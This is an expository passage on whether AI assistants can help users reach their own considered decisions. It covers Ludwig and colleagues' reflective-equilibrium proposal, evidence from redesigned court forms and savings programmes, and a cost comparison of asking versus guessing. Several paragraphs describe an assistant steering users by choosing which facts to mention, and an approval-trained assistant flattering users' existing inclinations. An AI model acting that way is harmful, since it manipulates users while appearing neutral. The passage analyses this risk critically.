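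Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, want assistants to do more than collect answers. They write D for the decision a person actually makes, and D* for the one they would make after careful thought with all the information available at the time. The mistake is then

ε = D − D*.

Relying on revealed preference means assuming that people make no mistakes (ε is zero). Nudging people, for example by enrolling all employees in a pension unless they opt out, means assuming that everyone errs in the same direction. Designers of typical recommenders assume that people's mistakes average out to zero once the system has accounted for their circumstances. Ludwig and colleagues think that people make real mistakes and also differ in what they want, so an assistant should help each person get closer to their own D*. They call this "reflective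 equilibrium", a term from the philosopher John Rawls.

An assistant could do this by explaining the options, supplying forecasts or pointing out common errors. In an old experiment, 85% of students said they would spend a company's last $1 million of research money to finish a plane it had already spent money on, even though a competitor had a better and cheaper one. Most students turned down the same investment when they weren't told about the earlier spending. GPT-4o was given the problem and advised ignoring past spending, but Ludwig and colleagues didn't test whether students would follow that advice.

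The evidence for clear explanations is better. In one analysis, 47% of people in New York who received a court summons for a minor offence failed to appear. Researchers redesigned the form to put the time and place near the top, which cut missed appearances by 7 percentage points. This probably helped people do what they wanted, because hardly anyone wants an arrest warrant for missing court. GPT-4o's advice about the plane is also sound if profit is all that matters. It is much harder to say what D* is for someone deciding whether to save more for retirement or spend the money on visiting elderly parents.

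An assistant that chooses which facts to mention can steer people towards a decision while appearing to help them reflect. Ludwig and colleagues' proposal makes this more likely in one respect, because it lets the algorithm do much of the thinking as long as the result matches the person's considered judgement. The developer then has to work out what that judgement would be, which is the inversion problem again. The company may also have an interest in the answer, for instance if it earns a commission on credit cards. And an assistant trained on users' approval may learn to present whatever they were already inclined to do as the product of careful thought.

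Ludwig and colleagues admit that measuring reflective equilibrium is an unsolved problem. They propose showing a small random sample of users other suggestions and other ways of framing the decision, a test they describe as imperfect. If users stick to their choice, that counts as a sign they have reached their considered judgement.

But people also stick to a choice when they are stubborn, or when someone has thoroughly persuaded them. If an assistant convinced tenants that changing a washer is dangerous, they would stick firmly to calling a plumber. A developer could learn more by randomly varying what the assistant says first. Suppose 70% of tenants call a plumber when it opens with the case for calling one, and 40% when it opens with a repair guide. At most one of those figures can match what tenants would choose on reflection, so the assistant must be steering at least one of the groups.

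### Using records to choose the questions

Records and questions can make up for each other's weaknesses. Suppose an assistant handles 100 requests like the one about the letter. From the tenant's past messages, it is 95% sure what they mean in 50 cases and 60% sure in the other 50. With the same costs as before:

| Policy | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Always guess | 50 × 0.5 + 50 × 4 = 225 minutes |
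| Always ask | 100 × 1 = 100 minutes |
| Ask only when 60% sure | 50 × 0.5 + 50 × 1 = 75 minutes |

The records save the tenant half of the questions, and asking the rest prevents most of the time-consuming mistakes. But this depends on the assistant being right in about 95% of the cases where it claims to be 95% sure. If it is right in only 70% of them, guessing takes an average of 3 minutes per case, or 150 minutes for the 50 cases. The mixed policy then takes 200 minutes, twice as long as always asking.

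Byproduct data can easily produce this sort of overconfidence, as with the taxi drivers who all overlook the same shortcut. The assistant could reduce this risk by occasionally asking users even when its confidence is high, and comparing their answers with its predictions. Platforms do something similar when they survey a small sample of users about posts that their models have already scored.

There is little direct evidence on combining asking with watching. The agent that Zhao and colleagues built from screen recordings lets the user add information before it acts. But their trial compared it with another agent that also relied on recordings, so it doesn't show how much the added information helped, or whether a five-minute interview would have done as well. A question would at least have helped with the participant whom the system observed only during spring break, because she could have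 said it wasn't a normal week.

The best real example that Ludwig and colleagues describe involved a human adviser. In Save More Tomorrow, a savings programme that Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi reported in 2004, a consultant offered to meet 315 employees of a company, and 286 accepted. His software usually recommended the largest contribution that the pension plan allowed, but he had noticed that the average worker who received this recommendation did nothing. So before running the software, he reviewed each person's current plan and asked how much more they were willing to save. He limited the recommended increase to 5% unless they were willing to raise their contribution by more.

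Of the employees he met, 28% raised their contributions at once. Another 56% agreed to start with their next pay rise, an option the programme was designed to offer, and 16% chose not to save more. The plan records showed how much each person was allowed to save, and he learned from talking to them that most were living from payslip to payslip. We can't tell from these figures how much of the effect came from asking and how much from the pay-rise option, or whether the 16% were making a mistake.
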